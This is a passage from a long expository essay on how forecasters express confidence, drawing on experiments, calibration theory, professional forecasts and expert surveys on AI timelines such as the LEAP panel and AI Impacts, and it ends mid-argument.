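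Each participant had one of four fictional advisers. The confident ones claimed to be 95% sure on average and the cautious ones 30%. On the first five photographs, an adviser was either always right or always wrong by at least two ranges, and participants learned the true weight each time. For the other five, the adviser gave a range but no confidence level, and participants received no feedback. This let Sah and colleagues test whether the adviser's early performance still affected how far people moved their estimates.

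When feedback was free and immediate, confidence helped accurate advisers, but confident advisers who were inaccurate received low credibility ratings. In the second study, feedback was either unavailable or costly, and confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying information about an adviser's record when the adviser was more confident. Overconfident advisers may therefore go undetected, since the listeners they impress are less likely to check their records.

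The second study is more relevant to long-range forecasts, which are very difficult or impossible to check. Even when listeners can check, the first study probably overstates how well they catch overconfidence, because its participants faced a glaring case. A well-calibrated adviser who was 95% sure on five occasions would be wrong every time with a probability of only about three in ten million. By contrast, if a geologist says 90% about events that happen 70% of the time, there is about a one in six chance that her first five will all happen. Her listeners would need many more outcomes to notice her overconfidence, and might never get them.

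### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

An adviser can sound confident by stating an extreme probability or by stating a moderate one without hesitation. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tried to separate the two in eleven studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

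As in earlier research, participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not think less of advisers for giving a range of outcomes, stating a numerical probability or saying that one event was more likely than another. When they had to choose between advisers directly, most leaned toward the one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. However, participants disliked the word "probably", even from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

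These results suggest that experts don't need to feign certainty to keep their listeners' respect. A geologist who believes 70% can tell the council "there is a 70% chance", provided she doesn't apologise for it. She may still be tempted to say 85%, because participants looked more favourably on probabilities such as 73% or 85% than on figures close to 50%, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. This preference is partly reasonable, since a forecast near 50% gives a listener little help in choosing. But an expert whose accuracy nobody will check can earn the same approval by stating a probability further from 50% than the one she believes.

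In the 2018 studies and the stock experiments, participants judged advisers. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, tested whether stating a range around a best guess affects how people use advice. In twelve studies, 17,615 participants made their own predictions, mostly of scores in American sports, and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. In most of the studies, they had to choose which of the two predictions to submit for a bonus.

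Half of the participants in a typical study saw only the best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. The rest also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60 points. In eleven of the twelve studies, people followed the advice somewhat more when it came with a range. In the ten sports studies, the difference was about three percentage points and was statistically significant in five.

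Giving a range makes advice slightly but consistently more persuasive. The effect did not depend on whether participants knew the adviser's past results or on whether the advice was good. In one study, the researchers gave some participants predictions they had deliberately made worse by adding or subtracting several hits from a sensible baseball forecast.

Gaertig and Simmons offer two explanations. People who know that the world is uncertain may distrust an adviser who seems to know exactly what will happen. When an adviser gives a range, people can also check whether their own guess falls within it, and may decide to defer to the adviser if it doesn't.

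The experiments compared advice that included a range with advice that did not, which limits what we can learn from them about overstated confidence. A guess of 45 points with no range makes no claim to precision that could be false. The experiments did not include an overconfident forecaster, such as one who gives a range of 42 to 48 and calls it 90% certain. One study did compare 75% ranges with 95% ranges and found no difference, but both were honest descriptions of the same forecast. Gaertig and Simmons themselves cite an experiment by Radzevick and Moore in which people preferred advisers who gave more precise estimates. In ten of the twelve studies, the advice came from a statistical model, and people may expect error margins from a model but not from a geologist.

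Løhre and Teigen (2020), in *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, found that people accepted "It is uncertain" more readily than "I am uncertain", which places the uncertainty in the speaker rather than the world, from someone making a decision. Listeners did accept "I am uncertain" as a reason to postpone a decision and gather more information. Backus and Little's incompetent expert also prefers "It is uncertain", because she wants the council to think that nobody could have answered the question. If listeners can't check whether that is true, an expert can use the phrase to hide her own ignorance.

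### Do overconfident people say too much?

The listener experiments described so far used fictional advisers. When advisers are real, overconfidence affects who speaks as well as what they say. Grabova (2023), in *Confidence and Communication*, studied this with 474 participants at a Berlin laboratory. Each group had two experts and one decision maker, and all three earned more when the decision maker was better informed.

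Every participant first took a seven-minute reasoning test. In each group, the expert with the higher score received the correct answer to a question with two possible answers, while the other received an answer that was right only half the time. Neither knew which of them had done better. Each could forward their answer or stay silent. If both or neither forwarded it, the decision maker saw one of the two answers at random. Ideally, the better performer would forward their answer and the other would stay silent.

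Grabova used easy and hard tests to change people's confidence. After the easy test, participants put their chance of having beaten a random opponent at 63% on average, and after the hard test at 37%, although the true average must be 50%. Two further treatments also used the hard test. In one, experts learned who had done better, and in the other, they earned an extra €2 if the decision maker saw their answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the shares of groups in which one, both or neither of the experts spoke.

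| Treatment | Better performers who spoke | Weaker performers who spoke | Chance that the advice was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 51% | 49% | 76% |
| Easy test | 98% | 67% | 83% |
| Hard test, reward for being heard | 67% | 60% | 77% |
| Hard test, feedback on who did better | 100% | 17% | 96% |

Confident people talked more, and many of them should have kept quiet. But the advice didn't get worse, because the easy test also led almost all the better performers to speak. After the hard test, nearly half of them stayed silent. The typical better performer underrated herself by 16 percentage points. Information was lost largely because able people doubted themselves, much as in Kawamura's model, where an underconfident sender may prefer silence.

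The reward for being heard produced more talk but hardly any more information. Experts who compete for press coverage are in a similar position, though €2 for one answer is a weaker incentive than a public career. Feedback helped far more than added confidence did, but forecasters of distant events lack it.

The experts in this game had to pass on their answer unchanged and could not say how sure they were of it, so the experiment tests how overconfidence affects the decision to speak, not the number announced. Grabova's decision makers were also fairly good at judging how reliable the advice was in each treatment, although they underestimated the benefit of feedback by about eight points. A town council has had less practice at this and usually does not know how the geologist rates herself against her colleagues.

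### Do well-meaning senders adjust to distrust?

When listeners discount what they hear, an expert will distort her forecast only if she expects the discount and works out how to respond. Ballyk (2025), in *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, tested whether people do this when they want exactly what the listener wants.

Her game has three actions, one of which is right. The receiver starts with action 1 and thinks it is probably the right one. The sender knows which is right and earns more the closer the receiver gets to it. But the receiver might be hearing from a computer that always recommends action 3. A wary receiver therefore accepts a recommendation of action 2 but rejects one of action 3. When action 3 is right, a sender who honestly recommends it leaves the receiver at action 1. The sender earns more by recommending action 2, which moves the receiver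 closer to action 3.

A geologist faces the same problem if the council suspects that some of her colleagues always warn of a landslide. Valsecchi's expert exaggerates when she is distrusted, because the council discounts every forecast by the same fraction. Ballyk's sender should instead moderate her advice, because only the extreme recommendation arouses suspicion.

Most receivers were wary from the beginning, but the senders were slow to adapt. In the first of twenty rounds, only 21% of senders chose the best strategy, and 63% planned to tell the whole truth whatever it was. Although they learned after every round how the receiver would have answered each recommendation, only 45% were using the best strategy by the last round.

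Ballyk then let senders choose a separate set of recommendations for each way the receiver might respond. For a receiver who would reject action 3, 78% chose correctly, so most were willing to shade the truth and able to solve the problem. In another version, she asked senders before each round to predict what most receivers would do. Most predicted correctly, and the share using the best strategy was between 36% and 84% higher than in the same round of the original game. Senders in the original game had apparently told the truth because they were not thinking about the receiver at all.

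Many of Ballyk's senders missed the first layer of anticipation even with clear feedback, which fits poorly with models of strategic forecasting in which experts reason through several layers. Real experts seldom see how a listener would have responded to a different number, which makes this anticipation harder to learn. But they have years to learn it, and some have employers or press officers who ask the question that Ballyk had to put to her participants. Professional forecasters who publish predictions regularly and see how clients react should be among the most likely to have learned to shade them.

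## Evidence from forecasters whose predictions come due

Researchers can compare what rain forecasters, economists and stock analysts announced with what happened, because the outcomes are known within days or a few years. Unlike the laboratory researchers, they can't see what the forecasters believed.

### What a calibration record can prove

Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that the chance of rain is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the other half. If she announces those numbers, she is well calibrated. She is equally well calibrated if she says 50% every day, because it rains on half of all days. She is not well calibrated if she says 100% and 0% instead, because it stays dry on one in five of the days when she says rain is certain.

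In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) study how far a forecaster can depart from her honest forecasts and still pass a check of her record. Their listener believes her while her past record is good and ignores her while it is not. If the weather follows stable long-run patterns, she can pass by grouping days in any way she likes and announcing the average of her honest forecasts in each group. (The resulting announcements are called a *mean-preserving contraction* of the honest forecasts.) For example, she can announce 60% for a group that has two 80% days for every 20% day.

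| What she announces | Calibrated? | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (honest) | Yes | 0.16 |
| 60% and 40% | Yes | 0.24 |
| 50% every day | Yes | 0.25 |
| 100% and 0% | No | 0.20 |

Only the forecaster who exaggerates fails, but her Brier score is better than those of the two who merge. Her listeners can still tell the wet days from the dry ones, while the two who merge have hidden some or all of that difference.

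A calibration test catches some overstated uncertainty. If a weather forecaster says 70% every time she believes 80%, it will rain on 80% of those days and her record will show the gap. The test misses overstated uncertainty only when she merges days on which her beliefs differ and announces the average probability for all of them.

Merging can also be profitable. Suppose an analyst earns a commission whenever an investor buys a share, and the investor buys if the stated chance of a rise is at least 60%. The true chance is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the rest, so honest forecasts lead to a purchase on half of the days. But the analyst can say 60% on all of the 80% days and half of the 20% days, and say 20% on the remaining days. The share then rises on 60% of the days when she says 60%, so her forecasts are still perfectly calibrated, and the investor buys on three days out of four.

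A perfect calibration record does not prove that a forecaster knows anything. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that someone who doesn't know how a process works can still make calibrated forecasts of it, whatever the process is. Jain and Perchet find that an informed expert still has the advantage of being able to choose which forecasts to merge.

Their results assume a heavy penalty for failing the test. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, let the penalty vary. The expert in their model is a sales website that gains whenever a customer buys and loses more the further its claims are from the true frequencies. If the penalty is heavy, the website does best to merge forecasts as the analyst did. If it is light, the website's claims must be more extreme for customers to trust them, because a false claim then misses by more and brings a larger penalty. Even then, customers buy only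 some of the time. The extreme claims in this equilibrium are accurate, so a listener can't infer exaggeration from bold language alone.

Guo and Shmaya also checked a real claim by Redfin, an American property website, that houses it labelled "hot homes" had at least a 70% chance of receiving an accepted offer within two weeks. Of the 2,150 hot homes they followed in the Chicago area in March 2018, 53.1% had an accepted offer in time. Redfin profits from eager buyers, so it has an obvious motive to overstate demand. But the sample covers one county over two weeks, and Redfin could have reported its estimates honestly and still produced the same gap if that market had slowed unexpectedly.

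### How researchers look for strategy

Since calibration can't separate strategy from error, economists look for patterns that only a strategic forecaster should produce. The most common method is to check whether a forecaster's errors are predictable from her forecasts. Recall the forecaster whose private data point to growth of 6% when everybody expects 2%, with both sources equally reliable. Her best estimate is 4%. Ottaviani and Sørensen give formulas for what she would announce under different motives:

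| Forecaster | Announces | Average growth in such cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4.0% | 4.0% | None |
| Wants to look well informed, and the market takes her literally | 3.0% | 4.0% | Too close to the consensus |
| Competes with many others for a single prize | 4.5% | 4.0% | Too far from the consensus |
| Honest, but thinks her data are 1.6 times as reliable as they are | 4.5% | 4.0% | Too far from the consensus |

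The contestant's forecast is further from 2% than her best estimate because most of her rivals' forecasts are near 2%. If growth turns out close to that, she will share the prize with many of them. Moving a little further away barely lowers her chance of being right and reduces the number of people she would share the prize with.

If forecasts above the consensus tend to be too high and those below it too low, researchers can rule out simple herding. But an honest forecaster who overrates her own data makes the same errors as one who exaggerates to win a contest.

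Such a test can mislead in two other ways. First, forecasts vary less than outcomes do even when forecasters are honest, because they rightly give some weight to the consensus. If growth turns out to be 6% in this example, honest forecasters will have predicted 4% on average. Newspapers often treat this smaller variation as evidence of herding. Second, the same surprise can affect every forecaster. An oil shock makes fifty economists wrong in the same direction, so fifty forecasts for one year contain much less evidence than fifty forecasts for different years. Keane and Runkle argued that earlier studies had found biases partly because they ignored this.

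Ottaviani and Sørensen warn that researchers cannot compare cheap-talk messages with outcomes without first assuming what the messages mean. The natural assumption is that the forecaster states the number her listener ought to believe. A forecaster who can reveal only that her data point to growth above 2% will then announce the 3.1% that the market infers, and growth in such cases will average 3.1%. She passes a test of whether her errors can be predicted from her forecasts, even though she withholds most of what she knows. To detect this, a researcher would need her private data, which researchers rarely have, to see whether they predict growth better than her announcement does.

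Comparing named with anonymous forecasts avoids some of these problems, since a forecaster whom nobody can identify has no reputation to protect. Anonymous surveys of economists go back to 1946, and their organisers hope that anonymity encourages candour. It may not, because economists may give the survey the same numbers they sell to clients. Keane and Runkle say they do, and use this to defend survey forecasts as honest, but if economists shade the numbers they sell, their anonymous forecasts will be shaded too.

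### Economists and stock analysts who stand out

A third approach relates boldness to a forecaster's career. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, argued that age and standing should make no difference to forecasters who care only about accuracy. He used forecasts by 118 economists and 15 statistical models, which *Business Week* published at the end of each year from 1971 to 1992. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), economists moved 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus on growth for every ten years of experience. That is a sizeable shift when growth is often only 2% or 3%, and it made their forecasts less accurate.

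Most of the change came from 11 people who founded consulting firms bearing their own names. Economists who stayed with one employer changed little. Lamont argues that owners want publicity, and that a bold forecast helps them more if it luckily comes true than it hurts them if it is wrong. In Smirnov and Starkov's model, quacks risk a prediction only if their rewards are lopsided in the same way.

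The job change makes this better evidence than a simple correlation with age, but the forecasters may still believe their forecasts. Someone who leaves a bank to found a firm may do so because she has come to trust her own unusual views, and she also loses the colleagues who used to talk her out of them. The evidence also comes from only 11 people.

Stark repeated the test on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, an anonymous quarterly survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. His results, in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), contradict Lamont's. Stark points to a difference in the surveys' methods rather than to anonymity, and proposes a more general theory that accounts for both results. Ottaviani and Sørensen read his analysis as a sign that anonymous forecasters face much the same incentives as named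 ones.

Mitchell and Pearce's *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* reports evidence from the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. Most of the panel could not beat a random walk, which in effect predicts no change. Honest forecasters with so little private evidence should stay close to the consensus. But in Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest model, forecasters who know almost nothing spread their predictions as widely as the outcomes. People who wrongly think they can predict exchange rates would also spread their predictions widely.

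The clearest evidence of exaggeration comes from stock analysts, whose forecasts of company earnings were studied by Zitzewitz (2001) and Bernhardt and colleagues (2006). In such studies, researchers estimate what public information implied when each forecast was made, then compare the analyst's departure from that estimate with the actual earnings. If an analyst predicts 10 cents a share above the consensus and earnings in such cases average 6 cents above it, she has exaggerated. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that errors in these studies rise strongly with the forecasts, as they would if analysts were competing in a contest.

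This result counts against the model in which an expert shares the market's doubts about her ability and moves her forecast toward the consensus. It fits a model, such as one Zitzewitz has proposed, in which analysts know how able they are and want to show it. It would also fit if analysts sincerely give their own research too much weight.

The same dispute continues over the Survey of Professional Forecasters. *Biased surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2026) finds that individual forecasters overreact to information that only they have and underreact to information that everybody shares. Forecasters who want to stand out would do this, since shared information can't distinguish them from their rivals. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* (Broer and Kohlhas) finds that forecasters revise their predictions too much. It notes that both strategic and behavioural models can explain this, but favours overconfidence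 as the explanation. *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) also favours overconfidence. It separates the part of each revision that public news explains from the remainder, and finds that forecasters overreact to the remainder for almost every variable and cling too closely to their earlier beliefs.

Gemmi and Valchev try to distinguish strategy from overconfidence by looking at forecasters who have no strategic incentives. Federal Reserve staff prepare forecasts for internal use, and the public sees them only about five years later. These forecasts don't show the biases. This favours strategy as the explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because the staff may also be free of overconfidence. They produce each forecast jointly, so colleagues can correct one another's enthusiasm before it is final. A stronger test would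 follow the same people as they moved between public and confidential forecasting.

### How wide economists make their ranges

The Survey of Professional Forecasters also asks economists for probabilities. They divide 100% among ranges of growth or inflation, such as 2.5% to 2.9%, so researchers can check their confidence as well as their accuracy. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on a study of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. On average, the forecasters were 53% confident that they were right, but they were right 23% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were right only two-thirds of the time. Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) reports that the researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, found little sign that the forecasters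 were too optimistic. The forecasters' problem was *overprecision*, or too much certainty about a narrow range.

Whether forecasters understate or overstate their uncertainty seems to depend on how long they wait for the outcome. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, compares squared errors with the variance forecasters stated between 1982 and 2022. The ratio should be one if the stated uncertainty is accurate. For forecasts one to two years ahead, it is between two and four, so the stated ranges should have been about 1.4 to 2 times as wide. For forecasts less than a year ahead, it is below one, so forecasters overstated their uncertainty.

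These estimates are rough. For growth, the overconfidence is statistically clear only at horizons beyond six quarters, and for inflation it is not clear at any horizon. The pattern is still hard to reconcile with the view that overconfidence is a fixed trait.

A forecaster worried about her reputation might widen her range when the outcome will soon be known and narrow it when clients will have forgotten the forecast by the time it comes due. But an honest forecaster who adjusts too little for distance would do the same, stating similar ranges for next quarter and for two years ahead. *Liberty Street Economics*, drawing on research by Patton and Timmermann, suggests another explanation consistent with honest forecasting. Economists disagree about how the economy works, and their different models matter more at longer horizons, where there is less new data to correct them.

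### Cautious intelligence analysts and wet weather forecasts

Some professional forecasters are underconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored about 1,500 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports and found that the analysts distinguished well between events that would and would not happen, but stated probabilities less extreme than the outcomes justified. A calibration test detects this kind of caution, though it can miss the caution of forecasters who give the same probability to events that differ in likelihood.

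Intelligence services get far more attention for a confident mistake than for an overly cautious forecast, so analysts have good reason to hedge. The pattern fits a reputational motive if readers take the stated probabilities literally. But analysts who underrate their own skill, like Kawamura's underconfident sender, would produce the same record, and people who are seldom scored have little chance to learn how good they are.

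Bickel and Kim (2008) found that forecasts from The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, overstated the chance of rain. The Weather Bureau forecasts that Brier tallied did the same. Fear of complaints about unpredicted rain, which is a preference bias, could explain both. A habit of rounding small chances upward would produce the same pattern, even if the forecasters gave no thought to their audience.

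### Correcting political scientists for pessimism

Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, regularly asks hundreds of political scientists how likely various threats to it are. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compares their answers with the outcomes of 69 clearly bad events, such as deadly violence over election results. The average event had 254 forecasts. Experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, and 22% of them happened. In the October 2024 survey the figures were 44% and 11%.

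As in Brier's rain tally, a single tendency to overestimate probabilities could explain why some forecasts were too uncertain and others too extreme. Events that experts put at 40% to 50% happened less than a quarter of the time, so those forecasts overstated uncertainty. Events they put above 90% happened only 61% of the time, so those forecasts were too extreme.

Taking the median of all the experts' answers removes part of the problem. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50% occurred, while 13 of the 16 with a median above 75% did. Little then fitted a curve relating past forecasts to outcomes and used it to adjust the numbers:

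| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Individual experts, adjusted | 0.14 |
| Median expert | 0.17 |
| Median expert, adjusted | 0.10 |

A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. The adjustment barely changes near-certain forecasts but sharply lowers middling ones. It lowered the chance that President Trump would create a board to review generals from 70% to 41%, and the chance that the Senate would lose its parliamentarian by mid-2025 from 50% to 14%. The gains may be smaller on new events, because the curve is based on the same 69 outcomes used to calculate the scores.

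Experts who want to alert the public have a motive to overstate threats, like the geologist who wants more precaution than the council does. Personal reputation is a less likely motive, since the survey protects participants' anonymity. Several details suggest that the pessimism was sincere. The experts who rated American democracy lowest also made the most pessimistic forecasts, while specialists in American politics and people who had answered ten or more surveys were less pessimistic and more accurate. But an expert who was deliberately raising the alarm might also lower her ratings, so the link between ratings and forecasts is only weak evidence of honesty.

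The experts may overstate the probability of any dramatic event that a questionnaire describes to them, good or bad, rather than being pessimistic. Bright Line Watch had asked about only nine events that were not clearly bad, too few for a comparison. Some warnings may also have helped to prevent the events they predicted.

Bright Line Watch now reports its experts' forecasts with a correction for past pessimism. In *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), its survey of 568 experts, the adjusted forecast was a 14% chance that two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede after the 2026 elections. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction platform that offered a $10,000 prize pool for accuracy on these questions, put it at 17%. They gave a 45% chance that the administration would tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027 or 2028,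 well above the adjusted expert forecast. The correction can overshoot if experts have become less pessimistic or the world has become more dangerous.

A published correction also changes the experts' incentives. Bright Line Watch now openly discounts their forecasts, as the council discounts the geologist's, so an expert who wants readers to believe 50% has a reason to announce a higher number. But one person's exaggeration hardly changes the median of hundreds of forecasts, so this incentive matters only if many experts act on it.

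## Surveys and expert panels on AI timelines

Bright Line Watch can correct its experts for pessimism because it has 69 outcomes to compare with their forecasts. Most forecasts of when AI will match human professionals can't be checked yet, and some can't be for decades. Researchers can still find certain faults in them. If two experts are nearly sure of different decades, at least one is badly wrong. Answers may also change with the phrasing of a question, which has no bearing on when such AI will arrive.

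### How the LEAP panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has surveyed the same group of experts about AI roughly once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this project, known as LEAP. In its first three surveys, 339 experts took part at least once: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate geopolitical forecasts, and about 1,400 members of the public.

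Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's main lists joined. Of those who responded to the first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of the invited group but only 8% of respondents. The institute reweights the answers to correct for such differences, which barely changes the results. But reweighting can't help if, among economists of the same age and experience, those with strong views about AI are more willing to answer.

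For a yes-or-no event, panelists give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, so the outcome should fall between the outer two numbers half the time. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, whatever they predict, and can also win prizes for accuracy.

The institute applies the Brier score to probabilities and a different rule to percentiles. For the 25th percentile, the rule penalizes each unit of error three times as heavily when the expert's number is too high as when it is too low. She therefore expects to score best by giving the value she thinks the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below. For the 75th percentile, the heavier penalty is for numbers that are too low. Both rules reward honesty, but Murphy and colleagues point out that large prizes for the top performers could encourage more extreme forecasts, as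 in Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest.

A prize based on the outcome of a question about 2040 could not be paid for more than a decade, so the institute is considering payments that depend on how a panelist's forecast compares with those of others. If the rule simply rewarded closeness to the other answers, an expert with unusual evidence would do best to hide it, much like the geologist whose council never sees the outcome.

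The Forecasting Research Institute publishes medians, averages and percentiles for each group, and quotes panelists' written reasons without naming the panelists. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, for example, credits a comment about junior hiring only to "one forecaster". The institute can still tell which panelists are accurate, and plans to compare the long-range views of its best short-range forecasters with everyone else's.

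### The AGI forecast of June 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's eighth survey, from April and May 2026, which asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, and their median year was 2047.

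The date of 2050 is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Multiplying the experts' two answers gives a rough overall forecast (rough because the medians may come from different people):

| Chance that most panelists agree AGI exists | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming it happens before 2100 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
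| Overall | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. This is also a forecast of what the panel will say, so an expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will take ten years to admit it should answer 2050.

An earlier LEAP question shows how confusing this kind of wording can be. In 2025 the institute asked what percentage of panelists would describe AI progress by the end of 2030 as "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress and later reworded. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%. So should an expert who sees a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Readers therefore can't tell from an answer of 23% how sure the expert is.

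The institute's June report has the word "update" in its title, but it gives no earlier AGI date for comparison. The institute did repeat a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, measured on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose over about nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

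A rational forecaster can't expect to revise her forecast in a particular direction, so a shared rise means either that the news was surprising or that the earlier forecasts were too low. The rise is weak evidence that they were too low, because all the panelists saw the same news. The individual changes are more puzzling, since 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by as much. People who read the same news and moved so far in opposite directions may not have been very sure of their original numbers.

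### "All tasks", "all occupations" and the effect of wording

The longest series of AI timeline forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Its largest survey, in autumn 2023, had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%.

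| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date given for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. AI Impacts assigned people to the two questions at random, so the researchers who answered about occupations were not a more sceptical group.

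The questions did differ in what came before them. The researchers who were asked about occupations first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. This probably brought to mind difficult cases that a phrase like "every task" does not. Some may also have imagined when employers would replace people, although AI Impacts had told them to consider only what was feasible. The surveys don't show how much each of these affected the answers.

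Answers also depend on whether researchers are asked for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asked half of the researchers for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the probability at three fixed dates. In 2016, the median answer from those asked for a year was that "all tasks" had a 50% chance of being possible in 40 years. Those asked for the probability in 40 years gave a median of only 30%, and a single set of beliefs can't produce both numbers.

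One likely reason is that a researcher can name a year for a 90% chance only if she thinks the chance will eventually get that high. A researcher who thinks there is a 30% chance that the event will never happen has no good answer, but she can give low probabilities if she is asked about fixed dates. The LEAP question on AGI avoids this problem because panelists first say whether it will happen before 2100 and then say when.

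In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used a design that can measure the effect of question format within the same person. Each of their 1,147 participants answered two sets of questions in both the first and fifth surveys, once with probabilities and once with percentiles. If a person's two answers imply different beliefs and nothing relevant happened between them, the format is the likely cause.

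Question wording also matters when studying strategic forecasting. In AI Impacts' surveys, it changed how extreme the answers looked, even though the groups of researchers given different wordings had the same motives on average. An economist who compared the 30% with the 50% without accounting for wording might suspect one group of shading its forecasts.

Surveys are hard to compare because they define their milestones differently. LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet than AI Impacts' "every task", since it excludes physical work, allows the machine to fail on a tenth of tasks and lets it cost more than a person. Yet LEAP experts in 2026 gave AGI an overall chance of about 40% by 2050, while researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 gave the harder milestone 50% by 2047. The LEAP panel includes economists and policy analysts and was predicting a vote among its own members, so the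 gap doesn't show that AI researchers became more sceptical.

### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

When experts give percentiles, Murphy and colleagues can measure both how unsure each one is and how much they disagree. They fit a smooth curve to each expert's answers and average the curves into one. The variance of the averaged curve is the sum of two parts:

total variance = average variance of the experts' own curves + variance of the experts' means.

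Across the questions that allowed it, 49% of the variation came from uncertainty within experts and 51% from disagreement between them.

One question was about the share of American working hours that will involve help from generative AI in 2030. The median forecast was 18%. A quarter of experts gave a median of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. Half of the averaged curve's probability lies between about 7% and 35%. Of the variation, 53% came from within individual experts' forecasts.

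In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expect different rates of technical progress.

### When disagreement implies overconfidence

Suppose two experts forecast whether each of 100 milestones will arrive early or late. The first gives every milestone a 90% chance of arriving early, and the second gives every milestone a 90% chance of arriving late. Half of the milestones arrive early.

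| | Chance of "early" | Milestones that arrive early | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90% | 50% | 0.41 |
| Second expert | 10% | 50% | 0.41 |
| Average of the two | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

One expert might give each of 100 milestones a 90% chance of arriving early, while another gives each a 10% chance. If 50 arrive early, their average forecast of 50% is calibrated, although both experts are badly overconfident. No outcome could make both experts calibrated, because that would take 90 early milestones and 90 late ones out of 100. If 90 arrived early, the first expert would be perfectly calibrated and the average would greatly overstate the uncertainty.

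Averaging can also overstate uncertainty when every expert is good. Suppose two geologists start from 50% and each reaches 70% using independent evidence. Someone who knew both sets of evidence would reach 84%, but the average of their forecasts is 70%. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that such averages are miscalibrated even when the individual forecasts are well calibrated. The width of LEAP's averaged curve is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain experts ought to be.

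Two experts giving ranges that don't overlap on a single question is much weaker evidence of poor calibration than their doing so on a hundred. An expert whose 90% ranges are well calibrated misses one question in ten. Two such experts could give ranges that don't overlap on as many as one question in five, provided exactly one of them misses each time. Their disagreement about AGI might be one of those cases. Poor calibration is even harder to detect from LEAP's ranges, because they cover only 50% of each expert's probability. Two people could give 50% ranges that never overlap and both be calibrated, if the outcome always fell within one range or the other, but three people whose ranges never overlapped could not all be calibrated.

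The variance figures allow a better test. Suppose two experts expect values of 10% and 30%, and the outcome is 25%. Their squared errors are 225 and 25, an average of 125. The average forecast of 20% has a squared error of 25, and the variance between the two forecasts is 100, which adds up to the same 125. This holds for any number of experts and any outcome:

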